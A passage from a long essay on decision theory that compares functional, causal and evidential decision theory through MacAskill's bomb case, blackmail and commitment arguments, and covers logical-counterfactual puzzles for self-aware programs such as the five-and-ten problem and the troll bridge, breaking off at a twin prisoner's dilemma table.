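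CDT and EDT both recommend Right, since she can see the bomb and would much rather lose $100 than burn. FDT recommends Left. Under FDT, she considers what would be true if her decision procedure returned "Left" for this input. The simulation would then have returned "Left" too, so the predictor would almost certainly have put no bomb in Left, and she could take it for free.

Suppose that the simulated agent faced the same bomb and the same note, and let *L* be the sum of money whose loss she would consider as bad as burning to death. Before the prediction, her two possible responses to a bomb have these costs:

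| On seeing a bomb in Left | If the predictor is right | If it is wrong (1 in 10²⁴) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Left is empty, and she takes it for free | She burns | *L* / 10²⁴ |
| Take Right | She pays $100 | Left is empty, and she takes it for free | Just under $100 |

Taking Left is the better policy unless *L* is more than about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. If she values her life at $10 million, the policy costs her a tiny fraction of a cent on average. At that value, FDT would agree with the other theories and recommend Right if the predictor erred more than about once in 100,000 times.

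### What did the simulation see?

MacAskill does not say whether the simulated agent saw a bomb, and Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on MacAskill's post that this matters. If the simulation showed an empty Left box, the simulated agent would have taken it. The predictor should then have forecast Left, so a bomb in the real box means the predictor made a mistake. In that case, the agent's response to a bomb had no influence on the forecast, so UDT tells her to take Right.

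If the simulated agent did see a bomb, the agent's response to a bomb determines the forecast, and UDT recommends Left. But then, as in Neal's argument about simulations, the agent cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. Dai argues that if she cares only about what happens to herself, she should take Right, because her choice affects her only if she is real. UDT cannot represent such selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without identifying which person in them is "me". Dai thought this was a problem for applying UDT to humans, who plausibly have such values, but not for designing an AI, which need not have them.

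The note causes a similar difficulty. If the predictor wrote it before running the simulation, the note cannot contain the result. If the predictor wrote it afterwards, the simulated agent must have read a note that the predictor might never leave. So the case needs a counterfactual predictor, like the one that fills a transparent box. The rest of this section assumes that the predictor tested the agent's response to a visible bomb and an honest note.

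### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill uses the case to show that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state she is in and how much utility each act would bring should choose the act that brings the most. He argues that expected utility theory exists to deal with uncertainty, so an agent who has none does not need it to decide what to do. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy the principle.

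One might object that a careful reasoner is never certain of anything about the world. MacAskill replies that an agent has a credence of 1 in whatever she counts as her evidence, and that one could write a similar principle for near-certainty. The second reply seems enough, because someone who is 99.99% sure that she is looking at a bomb has almost the same reason to leave it alone as someone who is certain.

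Commenters on the post objected that the principle also rules out behaviour that many people approve of. Once Parfit's hitchhiker is in town, he is certain of the outcome whether he pays or not, so under the principle he should keep his $1,000. Another commenter, Vaniver, described a small-stakes variant of counterfactual mugging, in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1 on a fair coin but collects her winnings only if the predictor forecast that she would pay a loss. Someone who obeys Guaranteed Payoffs refuses to pay whenever she loses, so she never wins anything, while someone who pays her losses makes 50 cents per toss on average.

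Defenders of CDT and EDT already accept the verdict about the hitchhiker, so these examples will not make them give up the principle. But the examples do show that the principle is less neutral than it looks. Applying it requires agreeing that an agent who has observed her situation should consider only what her act will lead to from that point on, which defenders of FDT deny.

The horror of burning to death may also influence how people judge the case. One commenter pointed out that most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, although they take much larger risks for less whenever they travel. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less reliable. If it errs 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and one of taking Right costs $99. An agent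 who sees the fine and takes Left loses $1,000 when she could have lost $100. Her choice violates Guaranteed Payoffs as clearly as taking the bomb does, but her loss is easier to see as the bad result of a reasonable gamble.

### "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table"

Wolfgang Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and he published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his cases, a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin the victim and offers to keep it for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and the victim knows she will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on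 the table."

He also points out that, oddly, FDT rates refusing highly because of possibilities in which nobody blackmails her and she therefore has nothing to refuse. The bomb case has the same feature.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, adds a case in which the harm is expected rather than a rare accident. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor that is right 99.9% of the time simulates the agent and wakes her only if it forecasts that, thirty years after waking, she will painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. Waking up is very good for her. Under FDT, she should cut off the leg after thirty years, although she is certain to be awake then whatever she does.

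A defender of FDT cannot dismiss this case as one that will almost never happen, because people with FDT's policy usually wake up and then have to follow it. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, except that the person gives up a leg instead of $1,000. Many people would agree in advance to lose a leg in exchange for decades of life, as patients do when they consent to an amputation. But a patient still needs the operation when the surgeon begins, whereas the person in this case has already been saved.

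Bentham's Bulldog concludes from such cases that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are good to have or how to program an AI. If blackmailers choose their victims by predicting who will pay, it may well be better to be someone who never pays. But once the threat has arrived, the wise act is still to pay $100 and avoid ruin. If people who refuse do better on average, this is because the blackmailer rewards a disposition to act unwisely, as two-boxers say of the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

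Schwarz is more cautious about how much the examples prove. He thinks it would be insane not to pay the $1, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be irrational to pay. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

### Judging from before the prediction

Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, compared the agent in front of the bomb to a gambler who has just lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour. She can complain about her luck, but losing does not show that the bet was a mistake. Vaniver compared MacAskill's criticism to calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed.

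These comparisons show that the policy was a good one, but it matters to the critics that the agent sees the bomb before she chooses, whereas the passengers did not know when they boarded that the plane would crash. Demski therefore relies on the further claim that nobody should state a decision problem without a definite account of how agents come to be in it, which he calls the construction, and that we should judge an agent by how well it does across the whole construction. MacAskill's story includes a construction, since he specifies how the predictor decides where to put bombs and how often it fails. If he had specified only that Left contains a bomb and that Right costs $100, FDT would recommend Right too. Unlike CDT and EDT, FDT treats the two versions as different problems.

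MacAskill objects that we should not judge choices by our earlier probabilities. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. Avocado is the better choice by her earlier probabilities, but she should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the best policy by her earlier probabilities is to eat whichever she turns out to like. This answer works because a policy can respond to evidence. In the bomb case, however, the best policy by the agent's earlier probabilities is to take Left even after seeing the evidence.

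Schwarz would instead put followers of each theory into the same range of problems, regardless of how those problems came about, and compare the results. In front of a visible bomb, a follower of CDT loses $100 and a follower of FDT dies. Demski would run the whole setup with followers of each theory, including the predictor's response to them. Nearly all the CDT followers would then lose $100, and nearly all the FDT followers would lose nothing. Schwarz concedes that he cannot prove his test is better.

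Schwarz also describes a case in which he thinks FDT does badly even if we count its effects on which situations people face. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children. The man's own disposition to follow FDT brings him no advantage, because he benefited from his father's use of the theory. A commenter replied that FDT still makes it more likely that people like him exist at all. That is a benefit only if we count people who are never born as doing badly under the other theories, and Schwarz could see no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT did better.

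### The ransomware comparison

Stuart Armstrong argued in July 2026 that the bomb case looks less strange as a story about ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data, which corresponds to placing the bomb. The company can then pay $100 to recover the data (taking Right) or refuse and suffer a large loss (taking Left with the bomb inside). The extortionist predicts the response first and attacks only companies it expects to pay. A company with a firm policy of refusing therefore loses its data only if the extortionist misjudges it. Armstrong accepts that loss because the policy works in every other case.

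To make the comparison fit, he had to give the predictor a motive. MacAskill's predictor loses nothing if the agent takes the bomb. Armstrong's extortionist has a reason to leave alone companies that would refuse, because a refusal means it has wasted a hack and may attract the police and bad publicity. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay described a similar predictor, which is penalized if its bomb goes off.

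The motive does not change the agent's payoffs, so FDT's calculation stays the same, though the policy is easier to understand because people are familiar with deterrence. But a real company that refuses to pay usually also hopes other criminals will hear about it, and MacAskill removed this reason by making the agent the last person alive. Suppose the company is about to close and nobody will ever learn what it did. Then it is in the same position as Schwarz's blackmail victim, and anyone who agrees with Schwarz will say it should pay. The comparison explains why a company would want the policy, but it does not give the unlucky company a reason to follow it. Armstrong accepts much of this. He thinks critics judge the branch while defenders judge the policy, and that the word "rational" does not settle who is correct.

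Deterrence also does not require FDT. Schwarz notes that someone designing an agent could change what it cares about instead. An agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay even if it follows CDT, and blackmailers who can predict this will leave it alone. For a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares about what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks situations like Newcomb's practically never arise.

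### Are the two sides answering different questions?

If one side judges acts and the other judges policies, both may be right. MacAskill suggests something like this when he says that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, the criterion of success is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would lose to one who followed rules of thumb about protecting the queen. Similarly, CDT could be the correct standard for acts even if people do better by following another procedure. MacAskill favours what he calls global causal decision theory, which evaluates acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own effects. This view allows that a hitchhiker should be the kind of person who pays, and also that the right act in town is to keep the money.

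The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on an essay by Elias Schmied discussed below, thinks that CDT and FDT are both right, CDT about which act is rational and FDT about which decision algorithm is rational. Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm does not always output the rational act. He compares this to the familiar conflict between judging acts by their consequences and judging moral rules by theirs.

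In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues against this compromise. He thinks of an agent as many decisions that serve shared purposes, much as the parts of an animal's body do. Good advice should therefore not set an agent's decisions against one another. But under the compromise, the agent should become someone who would take Left, and then try to defeat that disposition if she ever sees a bomb.

This is a good reason to judge plans and acts by one standard, but it doesn't show that the plan should take priority when they conflict. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* (2026) discusses a principle of Brian Weatherson's that also requires plans and acts to agree: if it is rational to decide in advance to do something on reaching a certain point, it must be rational to do it on getting there. With some further assumptions, Weatherson derives a form of causal decision theory from this principle.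 Demski himself allows an exception for an agent that cares only about what happens in the actual world. It may refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, because learning how the coin landed tells it something about what it cares about.

### A theory of commitment

Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026), tries to keep FDT's recommendations without calling them rational. He starts from the point, accepted by all sides, that if you can bind yourself not to pay a blackmailer, and can do so before the blackmailer makes a forecast, you should. He then proposes binding yourself now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He calls this "the great commitment", and says that anyone who makes it will in practice act like a follower of FDT. Decision theory would then be the study of which choices are rational,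 and commitment theory the study of how to make our future selves irrational in useful ways. In his version of the bomb case, the agent panics, weeps and reaches for Right, but takes Left out of loyalty to her past self.

Some readers did not think they could commit that far. One said he would give up a few hundred dollars to honor a past commitment, but would not burn to death for one. Another was sure she would commit in advance to not dying, however much she disliked the alternative. The first reader doubts that he could carry out the policy, while the second rejects the calculation behind it, in effect by setting *L* above $10²⁶.

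Yudkowsky made a more technical objection in the comments on Schmied's essay. He argued that making a general commitment turns a follower of CDT into what he calls Son-of-CDT rather than a follower of FDT. Son-of-CDT considers only what the commitment can still affect. Suppose a predictor examines a follower of CDT on Monday, forecasts her choice in Newcomb's problem and fills the boxes accordingly. On Tuesday she considers making a commitment that covers all future problems, and on Wednesday she faces the boxes. By CDT's standards, nothing she does on Tuesday can change Monday's forecast, so she has no reason to include these boxes in her commitment. She therefore takes both boxes on Wednesday, while a follower of FDT takes one.

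Schmied replies that this makes no difference to humans, because nobody was predicting them accurately enough before they committed. This is reasonable about actual people, but the bomb case stipulates a nearly perfect predictor who is long dead. If the predictor ran its simulation before the agent committed, CDT gave her no reason to commit to taking Left. Another reader raised a related limit, that the commitment would make people updateless only about things they learn after making it.

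Dai rejected the proposal for a different reason in the comments on the LessWrong version of Schmied's essay. Dai argued that "rational" is part of our vocabulary for what one should do, and that it makes no sense to accept that we should force our future selves to be irrational before ruling out a theory on which we do what is rational at all times. Schmied answered that rationality might have two sides, one concerned with decisions and one with commitments. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he calls commitment theory a starting point for a fuller view that depends on metaphysical claims.

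### Someone who never committed

People who agree that it is good to commit to taking Left before the prediction can still disagree about what to do in front of the bomb. Suppose the agent did commit. If this changed her so that she cannot take Right, she has no decision left to make. If she can still take Right, she needs a reason to keep a commitment that has already had all its good effects. Philosophers call an agent resolute if she carries out an earlier plan against her present preferences, and they disagree about whether a rational agent can be resolute. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that she can. According to some, it can be rational not to reconsider a plan, and according to others, one should act on a beneficial way of deliberating even when it goes against one's preferences.

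These arguments help only if the agent made a plan. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* separates resolute agents from updateless ones for this reason. A resolute agent follows a plan she adopted, while an updateless agent doesn't need one. Under FDT and UDT, the agent should take Left even if she had never heard of predictors until she read the note.

Dai discussed such a person with another commenter on MacAskill's post. The commenter observed that even someone selfish would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes, so taking Right seemed to reflect only her failure to do so. Dai replied that the selfish person could accept this and still say that taking Right was rational for her, given her values and the fact that she had made no commitment. Dai did not know how to answer her without showing that such values are wrong. The commenter agreed, and added that from then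 on she could even adopt UDT with a utility function that counts only the copies of herself who failed to commit and then saw a bomb, in which case UDT would recommend Right.

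## The five-and-ten problem: a program reasoning about its own output

Under FDT, the agent facing the bomb must suppose first that her decision procedure returned "Left" and then that it returned "Right", and one of these suppositions must be impossible. Such counterfactuals about a program's output go wrong in the five-and-ten problem, even though it has no predictor and the right choice is obvious.

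A program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and the code of its surroundings, which pay it whatever it takes. It is a proof-based agent, meaning that it chooses by looking for proofs about what its acts lead to. A simple version does the following:

1. Search for a long time for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*", where *x* is larger than *y*.
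2. If the search succeeds, take $5.
3. If it fails, take $10.

One would expect the search to fail. In fact it succeeds, and the program takes $5.

### How the program talks itself out of $5

In logic, the plain "if" is weak. "If I take $10, I get $0" is false only if the program takes $10 and gets something other than $0. If the program never takes the $10, the sentence is vacuously true.

The other ingredient is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if S has a proof in this system, then S is true", it can also prove S. A system that could prove this conditional for every sentence could therefore prove every sentence, including the false ones. This is surprising because it sounds harmless for a system to assume that whatever it can prove is true.

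Now let S be the sentence "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of S.
2. The program finds it and, because 5 is more than 0, takes $5.
3. The program gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The program does not take $10, so the second half of S is vacuously true.
5. Therefore, if there is a proof of S, then S is true. The program can prove this much because it knows its own code.
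6. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of S.
7. The program finds the proof and takes $5.

A comment on Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) builds a similar proof without relying on the theorem. It uses a self-referential sentence, G: "if the program can prove G, then taking $10 pays $0". Suppose the program can prove G. By checking that proof, it can also prove that it can prove G, and from these it can prove that taking $10 pays $0. It can also prove that taking $5 pays $5, so it takes $5, which makes "taking $10 pays $0" vacuously true. This argument shows that if the program can prove G, then taking $10 pays $0, which is G itself. The program can follow the same argument, so it can prove G.

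The program can also prove "if I take $10, I get $10" by reading the code of its surroundings. Both this and "if I take $10, I get $0" are true, because the program never takes the $10. Researchers call the conditional with $0 a spurious counterfactual because it is logically true but useless for deciding what to do.

### What FDT has to suppose

Even if an FDT follower's procedure in fact returns "$5", she must suppose that it returns "$10". This supposition contradicts the fact, and by the principle of explosion, the contradiction implies that she gets $10, that she gets nothing, and that she gets a million.

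Yudkowsky and Soares first write their rule with an operator called "true", which would turn an agent's beliefs into those appropriate to a world where some logical sentence held. They admit that it isn't clear how to define this operator, and instead give the agent a model with variables for the outputs of mathematical functions. One variable might stand for the sum of 6288 and 1048, and another stands for the output of the agent's own decision procedure. The agent can use this second variable without knowing its value. To evaluate "$10", it sets the variable to "$10" and recalculates everything that depends on it, as one does after forcing the flame of the gas grill to low.

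This gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem. The graph has an arrow from the procedure's output to the payoff, with the equation "payoff = bill taken", so setting the output to $10 gives a payoff of $10. But whoever drew the graph supplied that answer. A program that had to build the graph from what it could prove would find proofs of both "if I take $10, I get $10" and "if I take $10, I get $0", and would need a reason to base the equation on the first rather than the second. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how to construct the graph.

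Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, explain why this is difficult. One has to separate algorithms from the physical processes that run them, and recognise an algorithm even when it is disguised or rewritten in another programming language. One also has to decide what else changes when the agent's output changes. If an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite 20% of the time, changing the agent's output should change the opponent's in that proportion. It is less clear how the change should affect an algorithm that never refers to the agent but whose output correlates with the agent's, or a person working from a rough mental model of the agent.

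Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that assumption may turn out to be contradictory. An agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of such questions, mostly about how predictions of its own behaviour would change. This is a fair reply for an agent that does not yet know its output, but the five-and-ten program fails because it can work out what it will do before doing it.

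### Changing how the program searches

The simple program searches only for proofs that favour $5. If it searched first for proofs that favour $10, the same kind of reasoning would lead it to take $10, so perhaps it just needs a better search order.

Proof-based UDT, the second of Soares and Fallenstein's two attempts, is a systematic version of this idea. The procedure lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best, it goes through the acts and looks for a proof that the act leads to that outcome. It takes the first act for which a proof exists. Here it starts with $10, finds the proof that taking $10 pays $10, and takes the $10.

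If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the program cannot first find a spurious proof that taking $5 pays $10. If it found one, it would take the $5. Peano arithmetic could then prove that the program took $5, got $5 and got $10, so it would be inconsistent. Soares and Fallenstein credit the general version of this argument to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

The argument requires the procedure to determine, for each sentence, whether a proof exists, which no computer can do in general. A real program must stop searching at some point. A commenter on *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* explains that a program that acts on the first proof it finds will probably find the right one first in a simple world, but is more likely to find a spurious one first as the world gets more complicated. Proof-based UDT also needs certainty. If an outcome depends on chance, or on other agents who are themselves trying to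 prove what the program will do, there may be no proof to find.

The procedure can also give bad advice about other programs. Take a program that ignores its input and always returns "Low". Suppose the payoffs for High, Med and Low are 3, 2 and 1. Arithmetic proves that this program does not return "Med", so it also proves that if the program returns "Med", the payoff is 3. If proof-based UDT checks Med before High, it outputs Med as the best option. The consistency argument does not help here, because the program under study does not act on the result. In their longer paper, Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex something must be before it counts as an agent with options, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify.

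Another repair, called the chicken rule, keeps the program from proving in advance what it will do. If the program proves that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. Suppose it found the spurious proof that taking the $10 pays $0. Since it can also prove that taking the $10 pays $10, it could prove that it won't take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. So a program with this rule never finds the spurious proof, as long as its logic is sound.

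Agents that use probabilities can do something similar by exploring, or occasionally choosing an act at random. Every act then has a positive probability, so the agent can condition on each one, and over time it sees what each leads to. But some acts are irreversible, and an agent that explores long enough may switch itself off. Exploration also shows only what happens when the agent takes an act at random, which may differ from what happens when it does so on purpose.

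Another approach is to hide the program's source code from the part that searches for proofs, so that this part can no longer prove which bill the program will take. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* noted that this seems to work by separating the decision process from the rest of the world. The separation does little harm when the choice is between two bills. In Newcomb's problem, however, a program without access to its own source code cannot infer that the predictor is running the same code.

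Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, proposes that the agent forget more selectively, keeping only the knowledge that it takes $5 with some probability *p* and $10 otherwise. Every value of *p* is then a consistent possibility, and *p* = 0 is the best. He regards the chicken rule as a trick for making the agent act as if it had forgotten.

Deciding what to forget is harder when later choices matter. In Leong's example, an agent that takes one transparent box is then offered $1,000 or $2,000, and an agent that takes both is offered nothing or $10 million. If the agent forgets that it prefers more money to less, it can no longer work out what taking both boxes is worth. Leong therefore compares policies that cover all the choices at once, and the best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million. He acknowledges that the method is informal and does not yet specify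 how similar the function imagined in the agent's place must be to the real one.

### The troll bridge

The chicken rule and exploration both solve the five-and-ten problem, but Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a case in which they fail. An agent wants to cross a bridge, where crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the version for proof-based agents, that means crossing when the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent takes whichever act has the highest payoff it can prove.

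Let T be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10". The agent reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove T, and suppose I cross anyway.
2. I would cross only if I had also proved that crossing pays more than −10.
3. I would then have proved two different payoffs for something I actually did, so my logic would be inconsistent.
4. The troll would therefore blow up the bridge, and I would get −10.
5. So if I can prove T, then T is true.
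6. By Löb's theorem, I can prove T.

The agent does not cross. Demski does not object to that decision, since a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and so the agent cannot prove that the bridge is safe. But he objects to the agent's reasoning, because it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead, it is certain that the bridge would explode, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

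An agent that can weigh risks can fail in the same way. Demski considers one that maximises expected utility, gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove, and follows a chicken rule, crossing if it ever assigns probability zero to crossing. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. The same argument still applies, and the agent again becomes certain that crossing leads to an explosion. It would refuse to cross even if an explosion left it only 0.000001 units of utility worse off than not crossing. An agent that simply weighed that risk would cross unless it was more than 99.99999% sure that crossing would cause an explosion.

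Exploration doesn't help either, because crossing at random is also a dumb reason, and the troll can punish it. Demski describes a learning agent that may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 on each deliberate crossing, until it finds the proof and never crosses again. By contrast, an ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards and does no logical reasoning, will keep crossing if it starts out confident enough that the bridge is safe.

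Some readers found the agent's reasoning sane. One paraphrased it as saying that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that it is consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so it had better not cross. Demski replied with an analogy to chess. A player evaluating a move has to work out its consequences without assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise she might avoid a good move just because it looks mad, even though her avoiding it is the only reason it looks that way.

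He also compares the case to the smoking lesion. Inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, since it would cause both the crossing and the bad result. A proof-based agent treats its own act as evidence, as EDT does, so it doesn't cross the bridge for the same reason that a simple follower of EDT doesn't smoke.

Using probabilities instead of proofs does help with some other problems that Löb's theorem creates. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem had obstructed earlier work on agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, but Demski and his colleagues obtain basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. Such agents still fail the troll bridge problem if they define conditional probability in the usual way, as one probability divided by another. An agent that is certain it will either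 stay put or be blown up must then be certain of an explosion given that it crosses.

In a comment on Taylor's post, Demski suggested treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them by division. The agent could then accept the proof and still think the bridge would probably hold if it crossed. He claimed a version of EDT built this way could handle both the bridge and the two bills. The agent would need another way to decide which conditional probabilities to adopt.

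### Supposing different source code

Taylor argues that we should stop looking for a theory of program-level counterfactuals, because reasoning about an impossible world must eventually reach a contradiction. One of the two alternatives she describes, counterfactual nonrealism, holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Before it acts, the agent doesn't know what it will do, and it uses whatever conditionals it can establish without that knowledge.

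This permits spurious counterfactuals, because an agent may become sure of its action too early. It also makes another agent's choice hard to evaluate. An observer with a faster computer may already know that the program takes $5, and for that observer every conditional that starts with "if the program takes $10" is vacuously true.

Taylor's preferred alternative is policy-dependent source code. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is "A", does X, and later considers what would have happened if it had done Y. Code A returns X in that situation, so a robot that did Y would have had different code, perhaps "B", and would not have learned that its code was A. The world the robot considers is therefore not the real one, but it is consistent. In the five-and-ten problem, a program that has proved that code A takes $5 can still consider what a program that took $10 would get, so it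 doesn't need the chicken rule.

If the code had been different, however, its history would have been different too. The programmers would have had some reason to write something else, and that reason would have had its own causes. Demski objected that the imagined world might then differ from the real one in ways that have nothing to do with the choice. Suppose an agent faces the same choice repeatedly, and going left always gives a higher reward. To consider going right, it has to imagine having a program with a built-in exception, such as "go right if you have done so less than a tenth of the time so far". The worlds that produce such programs may be strange. If one in ten of them is far richer than the real world, then after considering about ten exceptions the agent will probably find one that seems to lead to a much better outcome, and it will go right to be like the lucky agent in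 that world. By this reasoning, which Demski admits is loose, the agent never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time.

Taylor replied that it would be even stranger to imagine a perfect maximiser for which the worse option was somehow the best. Even if so, this doesn't explain why the wealth of an imagined world should affect a choice that could not produce it. One could require the alternative program to match the real one with a single exception, so that little else has to change. Taylor thinks many such exceptions would be "stupid" in the troll's sense, so a troll could still punish an agent for crossing because of one. She considers the theory unfinished, but more promising than one that has to make sense of contradictions.

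### FDT as a search over programs

In 2026 Beren Millidge proposed a reading of FDT that avoids operators and graphs. The environment is a computer program that takes a policy, itself a program, as its input and returns a utility:

best policy = the policy for which Environment(policy) is highest

For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the environment does the following:

1. Run the policy and record its answer as the forecast.
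2. Put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast is "one box".
3. Run the policy again and pay out according to its answer.

The policy "one box" returns $1,000,000 and the policy "both boxes" returns $1,000. CDT corresponds to an environment with an extra step, which overwrites the policy's second answer after the boxes have been filled. Millidge compares that step to a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the agent's hardware too late for the predictor to foresee. If agents could change their choices in this way, two-boxing would be correct. Millidge therefore sees the dispute as being about what kind of environment the agent is in, rather than how it should choose.

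The five-and-ten problem becomes trivial. The search runs the environment with "take $5" and gets 5, then runs it with "take $10" and gets 10. Each run uses a different program, so the search never relies on a false assumption about what a program returns.

But someone has to write the environment and insert a call to the policy everywhere the agent's decision matters. In step 1 of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs whatever policy the search is trying out. A real predictor examined the agent, which is the program doing the searching, not each candidate policy. To justify step 1, one has to claim that the forecast would have been different if the search had ended differently, and that claim is a program-level counterfactual. Millidge sets aside how an agent would construct such an environment and how it would search an infinite set of policies. He also notes that agents that simulate one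 another may never finish, although random policies can sometimes prevent this.

Searching over programs also departs slightly from FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it. An environment that receives a whole program can reward features of its code that don't affect its answers. If a predictor paid only people who followed alphabetical decision theory, Millidge's search would choose that theory, although Yudkowsky and Soares count this problem as unfair.

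### When the agent can compute the forecast

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses a case, described by Gary Drescher and known as "agent simulates predictor", in which greater computing power appears to make an agent worse off. Ordinarily it can hardly do so, since the agent can leave the extra power unused. The predictor in this version of Newcomb's problem is too weak to simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much it can compute. The agent can simulate the predictor in full.

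An agent that can't run this simulation knows only that the forecast will match its output, so it expects $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both. It takes one box, as the predictor foresaw, and gets $1,000,000.

The stronger agent runs the simulation and learns the forecast before it chooses. Whatever the forecast is, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor can predict this without a simulation, just by reasoning that an agent able to compute the forecast will treat it as fixed. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the stronger agent gets $1,000.

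The agent is much like an evidential decision theorist who looks into a transparent box and would have done better not to look. UDT protects an agent against harmful observations, but here the agent learns the forecast by calculation. An agent that updates on everything it can prove will treat "the predictor forecasts both boxes" as settled and stop considering whether its own output influences the forecast.

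The natural remedy is for the agent to choose a policy after only a little computation, then use its remaining computing power to carry it out. The agent would decide to take one box while it still regarded the forecast as depending on its answer, and would stick to that decision whatever the simulation showed. As with the digit of pi, it is hard to know how much to compute first, because an agent that computes too much learns the forecast before choosing.

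The predictor may also be unreliable, because an agent that can compute the forecast could deliberately do the opposite, as some agents can with the transparent boxes. The agent therefore needs some reason to believe that the predictor will be right about it, such as a long record of correct forecasts about similar agents. The case remains a problem for agents that have such a reason.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Vladimir Slepnev, in which an agent loses money by predicting better, even though no forecast is made beforehand. A person and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person doesn't know how the program works but has heard that it is an excellent predictor, so they write 9. The program simulates the person, predicts the 9 and writes 1,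 because anything higher would leave it with nothing.

Millidge attributes the program's loss to the other player knowing its policy, not to the program's skill at prediction. If the program always wrote 5 and the person knew this, the person's best choice would also be 5, and the program would get $5 instead of $1. But this works only if the person knows the policy. A program that always writes 5 gets nothing against someone who writes 9 regardless.

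### Are input-output maps enough?

Leong's solution to the hitchhiker's problem used input-output maps, which list what an agent returns for each input, including inputs it could never receive. The five-and-ten problem has two such maps, one returning "$5" and the other "$10". Both are consistent, and one can calculate what an agent would earn with each without supposing anything impossible. The maps may therefore seem to make program-level counterfactuals unnecessary.

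This works for anyone choosing from outside the problem. A designer deciding which of two programs to install can compare their maps, since she can install either one. It also works for a predictor, which only needs to know what the agent's actual program returns for a given input. Leong calls these problems external and contrasts them with reflective problems, in which an agent that knows its own code considers its own decision.

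In a reflective problem, the agent's code already determines which map it has. To work out what would follow if it had the other map, the agent has to decide what else would be different. When the choice is only between two bills on a table, nothing else matters. But if a predictor has studied the agent's code, the agent must also decide whether the forecast would have changed, and the map doesn't contain that information. Dai's UDT compares maps but leaves this judgement to a "mathematical intuition" that nobody has yet specified.

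To avoid supposing that its own code returns something else, an agent can imagine having had different code, as Taylor suggests, or forget which program it is, as Leong suggests. It then has to decide which other program to imagine or how much to forget. Input-output maps are therefore enough to state what a predictor forecasts and to choose a program before installing it, but an agent that can read its own code cannot learn from them what depends on its choice.

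## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy, in theory and in language models

An agent may have to decide what depends on its choice even when nobody has made a forecast. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players, without communicating, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the twin version, the other player is a copy of the agent. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the copy's.

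| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
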